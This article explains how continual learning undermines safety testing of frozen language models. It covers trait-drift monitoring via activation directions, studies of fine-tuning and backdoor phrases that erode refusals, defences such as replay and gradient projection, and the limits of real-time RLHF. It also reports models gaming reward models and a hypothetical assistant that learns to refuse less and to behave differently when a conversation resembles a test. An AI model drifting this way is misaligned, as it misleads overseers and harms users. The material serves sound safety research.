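# Monitoring trait drift in AI models that keep learning, and why RLHF is hard to run in real time

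## Models that keep learning, trait directions and RLHF

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. For most models, the developer freezes the weights after training, tests the frozen version for safety and then releases it. Some developers now want models whose weights keep changing after release, using data gathered in use, which researchers call continual learning. This complicates safety testing, because the model that people use in June may no longer be the one that passed its tests in January. One way to monitor these changes is to measure traits such as harmlessness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from the numbers inside the network, and to repeat the measurement each time the weights change.

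### The frozen model and RLHF

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing, the step that people overlook, means that conversations with users do not change the weights. A developer who wants to learn from those conversations collects the feedback, trains a new version out of public use, tests it and then replaces the deployed version. Users therefore talk to the same fixed version that was tested, called the release snapshot, and the test results hold until the next replacement.

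The Oxford post contrasts this order with a different one, using an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. A frozen CodeBot serves programmers for months with the same weights, until its makers release a second version. If CodeBot learns continually, its weights change whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Each change is an online update, meaning that it is made from data gathered while the model is in use. After six months of online updates, programmers are using a network whose weights differ from those the evaluators examined.

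Much of the behaviour that safety tests look for comes from a late stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to answers that people would prefer. The language model then answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. These answers are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the same version of the model that the algorithm is adjusting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers do all this in large blocks before release, and a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change the weights. The article describes this as a good thing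 for now, because if a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training.

### Three kinds of change

A model's behaviour can change within a single conversation even though its weights don't, because each answer depends on all the text so far. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in long programming sessions. They copied a session at a chosen point, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language was its favourite, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session itself. They also asked the question after meaningless filler of the same length, to rule out length as the cause of any difference. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the ordinary assistant manner.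 On one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. For example, one model said it had no favourite language when asked after the filler, but picked Python after the real session.

Ding and colleagues found that inserting one short exchange restored the usual style of nearly all the models they measured, although their placebo tests suggest that the exchange works more as a general reset of tone than as a reminder of identity. They use "persona drift" to mean only a visible change in response style. This drift doesn't change the model's weights, so a new chat starts again from the old behaviour.

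Stored text lasts longer, because a product can save notes about a user or a task and put them in front of the model next time. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing what the model has in its context. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an example from research that the AI company Anthropic published on 6 November 2026. Anthropic's researchers had its Claude models play the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. In one run the model wrote down that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west. Relying on that note, it fell off the same ledge three times and never reached the city beyond. The researchers then had the model compare its notes with the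 word-for-word log of the session, a process they call dreaming. The model found and corrected the mistake, then reached the city in slightly under two thousand steps. The error was entirely in a line of text, so a person could also have found and fixed it.

A change in the weights leaves no such line. According to the Oxford post, someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that an update has written into the weights. The behaviour that RLHF instilled also isn't kept separate from everything else in the weights. Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a model can lose its trained refusals this way as well as skills such as translation.

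How badly large models forget is disputed. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides from February 2026, the machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan calls forgetting less of an issue than it used to be. She notes that large models have more room and that developers have two common remedies: LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and replay, which mixes earlier training data into the later training. Transformer, however, mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Chan also considers the remedies incomplete, in particular because LoRA mostly handles a single round of new learning, while continual learning needs many.

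### How far weight updating had come by late 2026

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, the most capable ones, and was probably still some way off. The commercial products that have appeared since are narrower. The best documented comes from Trajectory, a startup founded by people from Google DeepMind and Apple. The company adapts open-source models to a client's needs and periodically retrains them on failures seen in daily use, according to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026). For Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants, the failures used are conversations that the assistant had to hand over to a human.

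MediaPost reported that Trajectory retrained models weekly at its launch and aimed to update them every hour or after every interaction. By November 2026 the company had raised a further $45 million and was opening its platform to the public. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* names Harvey and Rogo among the firms already training open-source models on the platform. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, a profile on the conference's site, customers decide which data enters training, and they run their own tests on each update and approve it before it reaches production. Each release is therefore still a fixed snapshot, but it is replaced sooner. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its own coding model as often as every five hours.

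Research has gone further than the products. On 27 October 2026, Google Research described what it calls the sleep framework, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains. While the model is in use, it holds new information in short-term components. During a scheduled offline phase, the model takes no input while the method moves that information into fresh long-term weights, then fine-tunes the model on practice text it generated itself. In a test where the model learned a series of new languages one after another, it lost the earlier ones with ordinary fine-tuning but kept them almost intact with the sleep method. The article treats use in Google's products only as a possibility.

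On 16 November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues posted a preprint in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights without training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. The newspaper found no independent replication.

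None of this is an example of a frontier laboratory changing its main model's weights while the public is using it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any laboratory does so, though, because companies disclose little about how often they update the model behind a product name. The Oxford post concedes that this is true of frozen models too.

### Why a test result lapses

An outside evaluator, such as a government's AI safety institute, tests a model and writes a report, and the developer then decides whether to release the model. The report is useful because users get the same model that the evaluator tested. With online updates, the model's weights keep changing after release, so the test results gradually stop applying to the model people are using.

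The Oxford post describes how CodeBot, an invented example, might change. Suppose CodeBot refuses a request to attack a piece of software, and the user replies that she is a security professional doing authorised testing, which is often true. If the updates favour whatever leaves users satisfied, CodeBot will learn that complying after a user objects to a refusal tends to go well. Over thousands of conversations it will refuse less, even though no one has attacked it. It might also become better at finding security holes because security researchers talk to it about them, or start behaving more carefully when a conversation resembles a test. The post has no figures for how fast any of this would happen.

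There is some reason to expect such changes to build up in one direction rather than cancel out. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a series on the forum LessWrong, likens learning in use to an extra stage of training whose objective is doing well at the job. A developer can remove training tasks that teach bad habits and add examples of good conduct before release, but afterwards customers choose the tasks. The post draws a comparison with people who bill by the hour, who can grow less honest about their time, and people in sales, who often get better at manipulation. The comparison is loose, but the point about who chooses the training data does not depend on it.

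Chan has two objections to retesting a model after each update. Full safety evaluations cost too much to run continually, and a model that keeps meeting the same tests may adapt to them, especially if the results feed back into its learning. The cost matters more when updates are frequent. A firm that updates one model once a week can rerun a decent set of tests each time, which is roughly what Trajectory's customers do. Chan also asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute. That would make 720,000 updates a day, and no team of human testers could check more than a small fraction of them.

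### Bounded and unbounded updates

Some kinds of continual learning pose the problem more than others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls updates unbounded if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one point in training) that was extensively tested before release, and bounded if the system stays within some distance of it. Updates also differ in whether a person can read what has changed. Text notes are usually legible and weight changes usually are not, though the paper allows for exceptions and treats both distinctions as matters of degree.

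Safety testing can still work for a system that keeps learning if what it learns is stored in a text file. An auditor can read the file, a filter can screen it, and if something goes wrong the developer can delete the notes and return to the version that passed. The writers expect companies to see this advantage. They think it somewhat unlikely that any will give the general public a system with unbounded, opaque updates, and they find it plausible that laboratories will keep such systems mostly in-house and release snapshots of them as often as they can test them. The public would then still get frozen models, while the developer's own staff would work with one that keeps changing and would need a way to decide which of its states is fit to copy and release.

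The same writers also give reasons for doubt. They expect open-source systems with unbounded updates to appear once the technique is common, and if those prove more capable, companies may follow. They quote the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a system able to invent whole new fields would have to keep changing its weights, because no amount of text in the context could carry that much new understanding. (Byrnes doubts that language models can invent new fields at all.) Text also has drawbacks. Months of accumulated notes form chains of events that testers can hardly imitate before release, and files that define a system's personality are easier to copy and spread than weights. Despite these drawbacks, notes are the safer choice where they are enough for the job.

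A limit on weight changes has to apply to the right quantity. The Rio Times describes a blog post of 2 November 2026 in which researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A rule that capped the share of weights an update may change would have allowed that edit. The Oxford post proposes limits on drift from the tested state but doesn't settle what to measure. The measure should track behaviour more closely than a count of changed weights does, and take much less compute than a full evaluation.

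### Reading a trait from activations

Chan suggests that classifiers that run on a network's internal activations might still work for checking changing models. They perform about as well as classifiers built from whole language models and use a fraction of the compute. She adds that no one has yet applied them to continual learning and that they are probably not sufficient. Trait directions belong to the same family of methods.

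As a network processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A trait direction is a direction in that space along which a trait such as sycophancy rises or falls. Researchers find one by comparing activations on text that shows the trait with activations on text that does not. Later papers credit the approach to Chen and colleagues (2025), who called such directions persona vectors.

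To take a reading, a monitor runs a fixed set of prompts through the model, averages the activations at one layer, and measures how far the average lies along the trait direction. Mathematicians call this a projection. With $v$ for the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\bar{a}_t$ for the average activation after update $t$, the trait reading $r_t$ and the trait drift $d_t$ are

$$r_t = v \cdot \bar{a}_t, \qquad d_t = r_t - r_0,$$

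where $r_0$ is the reading of the release snapshot. The prompts have to stay the same, or the drift would mix changes in the weights with the changes that any new context brings about.

In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the direction for sycophancy is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. In the release snapshot, the average activation is (10, 5), so the reading is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. After some online updates, the average is (9, 7), so the reading is 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 11. The drift is +1, towards more sycophancy. Whether +1 is a lot depends on how much the reading moves under updates known to be harmless, and on how much behaviour changes along with the reading.

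The toy case also shows that a reading does not measure movement perpendicular to the trait direction. The average moved by −1 in one coordinate and +2 in the other, a distance of about 2.24. This movement combines a step of length 1 along the trait direction with a perpendicular step of length 2, which did not affect the reading. If the average had made only the perpendicular step, from (10, 5) to (8.4, 6.2), the reading would have stayed at exactly 10, however much some other trait had changed. A monitor therefore needs a direction for each trait it is meant to track.

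Averaging also hides how drift is distributed across prompts. With a hundred prompts, an average drift of +1 can mean that the reading rose by 1 on every prompt, or that it rose by 100 on one prompt and didn't change on the others. In the second case, the model might flatter users excessively on one subject and behave normally on all others.

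## Continued training that weakens safety training

Experiments since 2023 have shown that ordinary updates can change how safely a model behaves, which makes trait drift worth measuring. In *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (2023), Qi and colleagues took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on new data. As few as ten harmful examples could compromise the refusals. Harmless data also weakened them, though less.

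Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

A developer who keeps training a model on user data can try to screen out insecure code and harmful examples. Harmless data can also weaken safety training, and this is harder to prevent because there is nothing obvious to remove.

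### Chemistry lessons and jailbreaks

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained safety-trained models further on chemistry and measured how this affected their safety, to test whether values last longer when a model learns them early. Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text. Developers normally add the assistant's values only afterwards, in post-training. Minder and colleagues wrote a constitution of 35 articles covering topics such as honesty and manipulation, and had another language model add short first-person comments based on it to about 10% of the pretraining documents.

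They trained five versions of a model with 3 billion weights on the same 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The ordinary version was trained without the comments. So was a filtered version, which also learned nothing from documents that a classifier had marked as harmful. The other three were trained with the comments throughout pretraining, only in its final phase, or in both. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, a tenth of which dealt with safety.

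The researchers trained each finished model on 60,000 samples of chemistry-education material. In separate runs, they mixed in 3,000 safety conversations from the original post-training, a replay rate of 5%. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with. They counted a request as a success if any of five sampled answers complied, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. On requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, the rate was about 2% before the chemistry training, between 20% and 60% after chemistry alone, depending on the version, and about 2% with replay.

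Both sets of runs started from the undamaged models, so the experiment shows that a little safety data can prevent the damage. It did not test whether the same data would repair a model that had already stopped refusing harmful requests.

Minder and colleagues measured values separately from jailbreak resistance. One test presents a scenario with four actions, only one of which complies with the constitution. In one scenario, a town wants more households to compost. The right option is to publish the real figures and let people decide, and the wrong ones include shaming households that haven't joined. Another test uses moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, such as whether an AI should report that results were fabricated in a trial of a life-saving drug or hide the fabrication so patients can keep getting the drug.

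Chemistry training lowered the scores of all five versions on both tests. The two versions that had seen the comments from the start of pretraining still scored best, but they had no clear advantage against jailbreaks. Replay restored most of what the models had lost on values. The size of the loss is less certain than the ranking because the researchers scored the chemistry-trained models differently from the others. Those models could no longer answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to begin each answer for them with a fixed phrase.

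Other experiments in the paper also separated values from refusals. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing from the network's activations, jailbreak resistance collapsed in every version, but the versions with early comments still scored higher on values. Adding more safety conversations to post-training reduced jailbreaks but barely changed the value scores. A model can therefore keep choosing the honest option in a dilemma after it has started to help with harmful requests, so anyone monitoring it needs to measure both values and refusals.

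These are small models and one new subject. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the results hold at the scale of frontier models.

### Why safety training gives way

The simplest explanation is catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as the first task a model learns and the user's subject as the second. If the weights that produce refusals also affect performance on the second task, training will change them to improve that performance, and nothing in the training objective preserves the refusals.

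Another explanation is that further training tends to move a safety-trained model in a particular direction, back towards its pretrained behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from work on this tendency by Ji and colleagues (2024), who call it elasticity. On this account, the pretraining text has more influence on the model than the safety data because there is vastly more of it. Pretraining text mostly doesn't teach a model to refuse, so a model that reverts would refuse less often.

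Bach and colleagues looked for this effect in individual training examples. The gradient of an example is the list of weight changes that would increase the model's error on it fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, and an example with a larger gradient changes them more. The researchers picked the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients from a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and, for comparison, 3,000 with gradients near the median size. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set and then measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ.

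The copy trained on large gradients ended up closer to the pretrained model than the other copy did (0.14 against 0.18) and further from the safety-trained one (0.25 against 0.17). Its attack success rate was 18.4%, compared with 5.8% for the other copy and 2.1% for the model before fine-tuning. These results fit elasticity better than random damage, which would not be expected to bring the model closer to its pretrained state. But when the researchers compared the gradients directly with the path back to the pretrained weights, they found a modest link that appeared in different parts of the network in different models.

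Bach and colleagues also found that many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where the safety-trained model would have written something longer. An example can therefore cause a large change to the weights because of its format, even when its content is harmless.

Peng and colleagues (2024) moved a model's weights in random directions and found that the attack success rate stayed low up to some distance, then jumped. They call the region where it stays low a safety basin. If online updates approached the edge of such a basin, tests of refusals might give little warning before the model failed. But training doesn't move weights in random directions, so the jump might be less sharp along the path of real updates.

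### Defences that keep old safety examples

When a developer replays old safety prompts and refusals during continued training, weight changes that make those refusals less likely increase the loss on these examples.

Dark Experience Replay (DER), which Alssum and colleagues adapted for safety, stores more than the text of the refusal. Before fine-tuning begins, the developer runs the safety-trained model on the stored prompts and saves its logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. During fine-tuning, the training objective is

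$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \,\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new data, $z$ the saved scores for a stored prompt $x$, $f_\theta(x)$ the scores that the changing model gives now, and $\lambda$ a number that sets how much the old behaviour counts. In practice the second term is an average over stored prompts. Plain replay only asks the model to keep producing the refusal. DER also penalises changes in the scores of the alternatives, so it can detect that a refusal has become less secure while the text is still the same.

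Gradient projection uses the stored examples to alter the update itself. At each step, the method known as A-GEM computes one gradient $g$ from the new data and another, $s$, from the stored safety examples. If their dot product $g \cdot s$ is negative, the planned step would increase the model's error on the safety examples. A-GEM then replaces $g$ with

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot s}{s \cdot s}\, s.$$

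Suppose the model has only two weights, with $g = (3, -2)$ and $s = (0, 1)$. The dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict. The formula gives $g' = (3, 0)$. The model still learns from the new data by changing its first weight, but the second weight, which safety depends on, stays the same. The method is exact only for very small steps, because the gradients change as the weights move.

To compare the methods, Alssum and colleagues safety-trained open models on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned them with LoRA on school maths, film-review sentiment, or Python code. They repeated the experiment with harmful examples making up 10% of the new data. The table shows attack success rates (%) for LLaMA2-7B, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. Elastic weight consolidation, included for contrast, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for safety rather than storing examples.

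| New data | Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Harmless | Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Harmless | A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Harmless | DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10% harmful | Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| 10% harmful | Plain mixing of safety examples | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 10% harmful | A-GEM | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
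| 10% harmful | DER | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

With harmless data, ordinary fine-tuning on maths did about ten times as much damage as fine-tuning on film reviews. If users have moved on to a different kind of task, a developer can't assume that an update is safe because the last one was. In the table, A-GEM also nearly matches DER on harmless data but does much worse when the data contains harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues put this down to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the safety training. Gradient projection, which A-GEM uses, is known to work poorly under such conflict.

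DER needed little storage. The maths runs used 250 stored examples, and cutting these to 50 raised the attack success rate on the partly harmful data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. However, after training on that same data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, compared with 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also solved slightly fewer maths problems. The high damage without DER may partly reflect the short safety training the researchers gave these models, and a commercial model might be damaged less.

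Gradient projection can also protect a model's general skills during safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute gradients on small sets of general tasks and remove the component along those gradients from every safety update. The method recomputes the gradients at regular intervals because they change during training. With this change, the average gain of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across tests of safety and general ability rose from 33.98% to 42.74%. Reversing the roles, so that projection protects safety while the model learns other skills, would give a defence for online updates, but the results don't show how well it would work. Sun and colleagues claim only local, approximate protection.

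### Defences that act on the new data

Bach and colleagues try to avoid using stored safety data by leaving out the training examples that would change the weights most. For each batch, their method computes the model's error on every example and drops those with unusually low or high error. It then computes a gradient for each remaining example and trains only on those whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. By default, it keeps a fifth of the batch.

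They tested this on four subjects in sequence: general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rate, averaged over the checkpoints after each subject, fell from 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 44.2% to 18.3% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The improvement depended on which examples the model learned from. Training on a random fifth of the data still left the rate at 31.1% for Qwen and 31.9% for LLaMA, and capping the length of every gradient while keeping all the examples left it at 31.2% for Qwen. However, the rates varied widely between stages, and 18.3% would be a poor result for a public product.

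Filtering out examples with large gradients also has a drawback for online learning. These are often examples the model predicts poorly, so if a product updates its model because users' needs have changed, the filter may remove examples that reflect the change. Bach and colleagues found competitive scores on the new subjects, but they used fixed datasets in which nothing changed midway.

Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, keep all the examples and vary how freely the model may learn from them. A separate safety critic gives each batch a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1. The training objective is then

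$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{new}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s,$$

where $L_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from a fixed reference model that is still safe. If $\beta$ can range from 0.1 to 0.9, a batch with no apparent risk puts 90% of the weight on learning the new data. A batch with the highest risk score puts 90% on staying close to the reference. One version of the critic is a language model that grades the answers. The other is a simple classifier that reads the network's activations before it has written anything, which makes it a close relative of a trait reading.

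Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs, with 20 passes through the set. Ordinary fine-tuning pushed the attack success rate above 96% in every model. Their method, adaptive regularization, kept it between about 2% and 9%. A fixed penalty for leaving the reference model kept it between 4% and 14%, so much of the protection in this test came from having a reference at all. The risk score made a bigger difference when the training data contained a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches refusals off. With the phrase present, LLaMA-3.1-8B complied with 21% of harmful requests under the fixed penalty and 3.7% under the adaptive one.

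It is less clear how well this method would work with chemistry lessons, for example. Goel and colleagues report that it also preserves safety when the training data is harmless. But the critic scores each batch for harm, and a batch of chemistry exercises contains none. The risk score should then be low and the penalty close to its minimum, even though training on harmless data can weaken refusals, so the minimum penalty may matter more than the critic for ordinary updates.

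### From a few rounds of training to thousands of updates

Every defence in these experiments adds some cost to each round of training, and a system that updates hourly would pay it hourly.

| Defence | What the developer must keep | Extra computation at every update |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Safety prompts and answers | Training on the added examples |
| DER | Safety prompts and the old model's scores for them | Training on the added examples and comparing scores |
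| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | Safety prompts and answers | A second gradient, from the stored examples |
| Selection by gradient size | No safety data | Separate gradients for most of the new examples |
| Adaptive regularization | A reference model and a safety critic | Reference scores and a risk score for the new data |

Replay at 5% adds little computation. Selection increased computation by 51% in tests by Bach and colleagues, who warn that this may rule it out for very large models. Goel and colleagues reduced their method's overhead by computing the reference model's scores for the whole training set in advance. An online system can't do that, because its next training examples don't exist until users supply them, so it would have to run the reference model on each new batch.

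Whether the protection would last is harder to judge. Like real systems that keep learning, the experiments made many small changes to the model. In the runs by Alssum and colleagues, training three times on 5,000 maths problems in batches of five made 3,000 weight changes. But the experiments didn't use a stream of new data that continues for months and shifts as users and the model respond to each other. They also didn't test replaying the same 250 examples for that long. A model could memorise those refusals and still get worse at refusing harmful requests that don't resemble them.

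The damage per update also isn't constant, so a developer can't project it forward. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion weights or fewer on three subjects in turn, without replay. After each subject, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model on a fixed set of prompts. A set of arithmetic problems consistently caused the largest increase, and Google's Gemma drifted more than the other two models. In some cases, the harm didn't show up in the scores on the subjects themselves. The study measured changes in the models' predictions, not their safety, but its results suggest that drift comes in uneven steps that depend on both the model and the data.

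The effect of a single small update is also hard to detect. If each update raised the attack success rate by 0.01 percentage points, a test with 300 harmful requests would be too coarse to detect the increase, because one extra success moves the result by a third of a point. After a thousand such updates, the rate would be 10 points higher. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would miss the change at every step, so each version also has to be compared with the release snapshot.

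Replay doesn't remove the need for that comparison, because it covers only the examples the developer thought to store. Replaying refusals of dangerous requests gives no particular reason to expect that a model will stay honest with users or avoid flattering them. The chemistry test and the tests of defences against later damage also used training answers written in advance. Products that learn from people's reactions to the model's own answers need reinforcement learning, and Minder and colleagues list as an open problem whether the values they instilled would survive reinforcement learning.

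## Why RLHF is hard to run in real time

Developers run RLHF in batches. To learn in real time, a product would have to repeat the whole process, from sampling answers to evaluating and releasing the new model, every few hours or minutes. Faster machines and automated raters can shorten most of the steps, but developers would still have to wait for some feedback and decide what a model should learn from people who disagree.

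### Weekly rounds in 2022 and 2023

Anthropic made an early attempt at a fast RLHF cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Paid crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter language models and chose the better of two answers at each turn. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the researchers added the new choices to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, used those to train new language models, and gave the new language models to the crowdworkers. This phase produced 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness but none from attempts to provoke harmful answers, so the safety data did not change.

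The researchers call this online training, but they trained a new model in each round instead of updating the same one. A bad habit in week two's model could therefore carry over to week three's model through the comparison data, but not through the weights.

They also tested whether fresh comparisons produced a better model. One model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers by the earliest model. Another learned from the same number, drawn equally from the earliest data, an intermediate phase and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the model with the mixed data. Because both datasets were the same size, its advantage came from the newer comparisons.

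Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in a similar way. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the paper that introduced them, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons from annotators in weekly batches and trained five successive versions. Before training each new version, it gathered comparisons of answers from the latest one, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it was trained on.

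Developers now have other sources of reward. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2026) lists AI evaluators and outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, alongside human preferences. Neither requires a person to read two answers. Cursor also learns from how programmers use its product, on a five-hour cycle that is far quicker than a weekly one.

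### Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

Sampling answers takes less time than the steps that follow, at least for short chats, but it can still be slow. Meta's engineers found that their training set-up generated text about 20 times more slowly than it should have until they gathered the model's weights on each machine before sampling. RLHF also tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, so raters have less to choose between. Bai and colleagues therefore showed crowdworkers answers from several versions of the model at once, and Meta took the two answers in each pair from different variants. In ordinary use, a product shows each person only one answer, so they have nothing to compare it with.

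Labelling takes the most human time. Suppose each cycle needs 10,000 comparisons and a rater spends three minutes on each, for a total of 500 hours. Fitting that into a five-hour cycle would take 100 raters working without pause. Running such cycles around the clock would take 2,400 hours of rating a day, or 300 people on eight-hour shifts. They would produce 48,000 comparisons a day, more than twice what Bai and colleagues collected in all their weekly rounds.

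The developer could collect fewer comparisons, but only up to a point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. A running product already has a reward model and would only add to its data, so smaller batches might be enough. But a small update produces a small difference, which takes many comparisons to detect. Suppose an update makes raters prefer the new answers 51% of the time instead of 50%. For $n$ independent comparisons, the standard error of a share near one half is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so the one-point difference equals two standard errors only when $n$ reaches 10,000. With 500 comparisons, the standard error is 2.2 points, and noise would hide the change.

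A comparison also carries less information when the two answers are close in quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences 80.7% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they called the difference negligible or were unsure. Two versions of a model five hours apart will mostly produce pairs of answers that are hard to rank.

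Raters make mistakes even without a deadline. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. Crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have caught by clicking on them. Raters with less time would presumably check even less.

The reward model turns these choices into scores. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

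$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Meta made only one pass through its data because longer training had made earlier reward models overfit, meaning they learned quirks of the particular examples.

### Over-optimisation and outdated reward models

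Meta next trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and limits how far each update can move the model. Training took 200 to 400 rounds, at about 330 seconds each for the largest model, or roughly 18 to 37 hours in total. A five-hour cycle would have had room for about 54 rounds. Newer hardware and smaller updates can shorten this step, so the time it takes is an engineering limit.

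Too much optimisation can make answers worse, though, because a reward model only approximates what people want. A language model trained hard against it will learn to give answers that score well without being better. Gao and colleagues measured this over-optimisation without paying for human labels, by using a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold model", in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose for a while and then fell.

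If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Take $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ as an illustration. The true reward peaks at $d \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of 7.4. By $d \approx 7.39$, a divergence of about 55, the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes that developers can't always scale up, because reward models of this kind (2023) usually start from extensively pretrained language models.

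For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The optimised language model then writes answers longer than any in those comparisons, even though the extra length no longer makes them better.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this problem begins with the first update. The reward model learned from answers by the starting model, $\pi_1$, but it now scores answers by a slightly different model, $\pi_i$. Unless the reward model can represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the old answers generally isn't the best fit to the new ones, and collecting more comparisons of the old answers doesn't fix this.

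Their partial remedy is to refit the reward model on the old comparisons with new weights. A comparison in which people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ counts with weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

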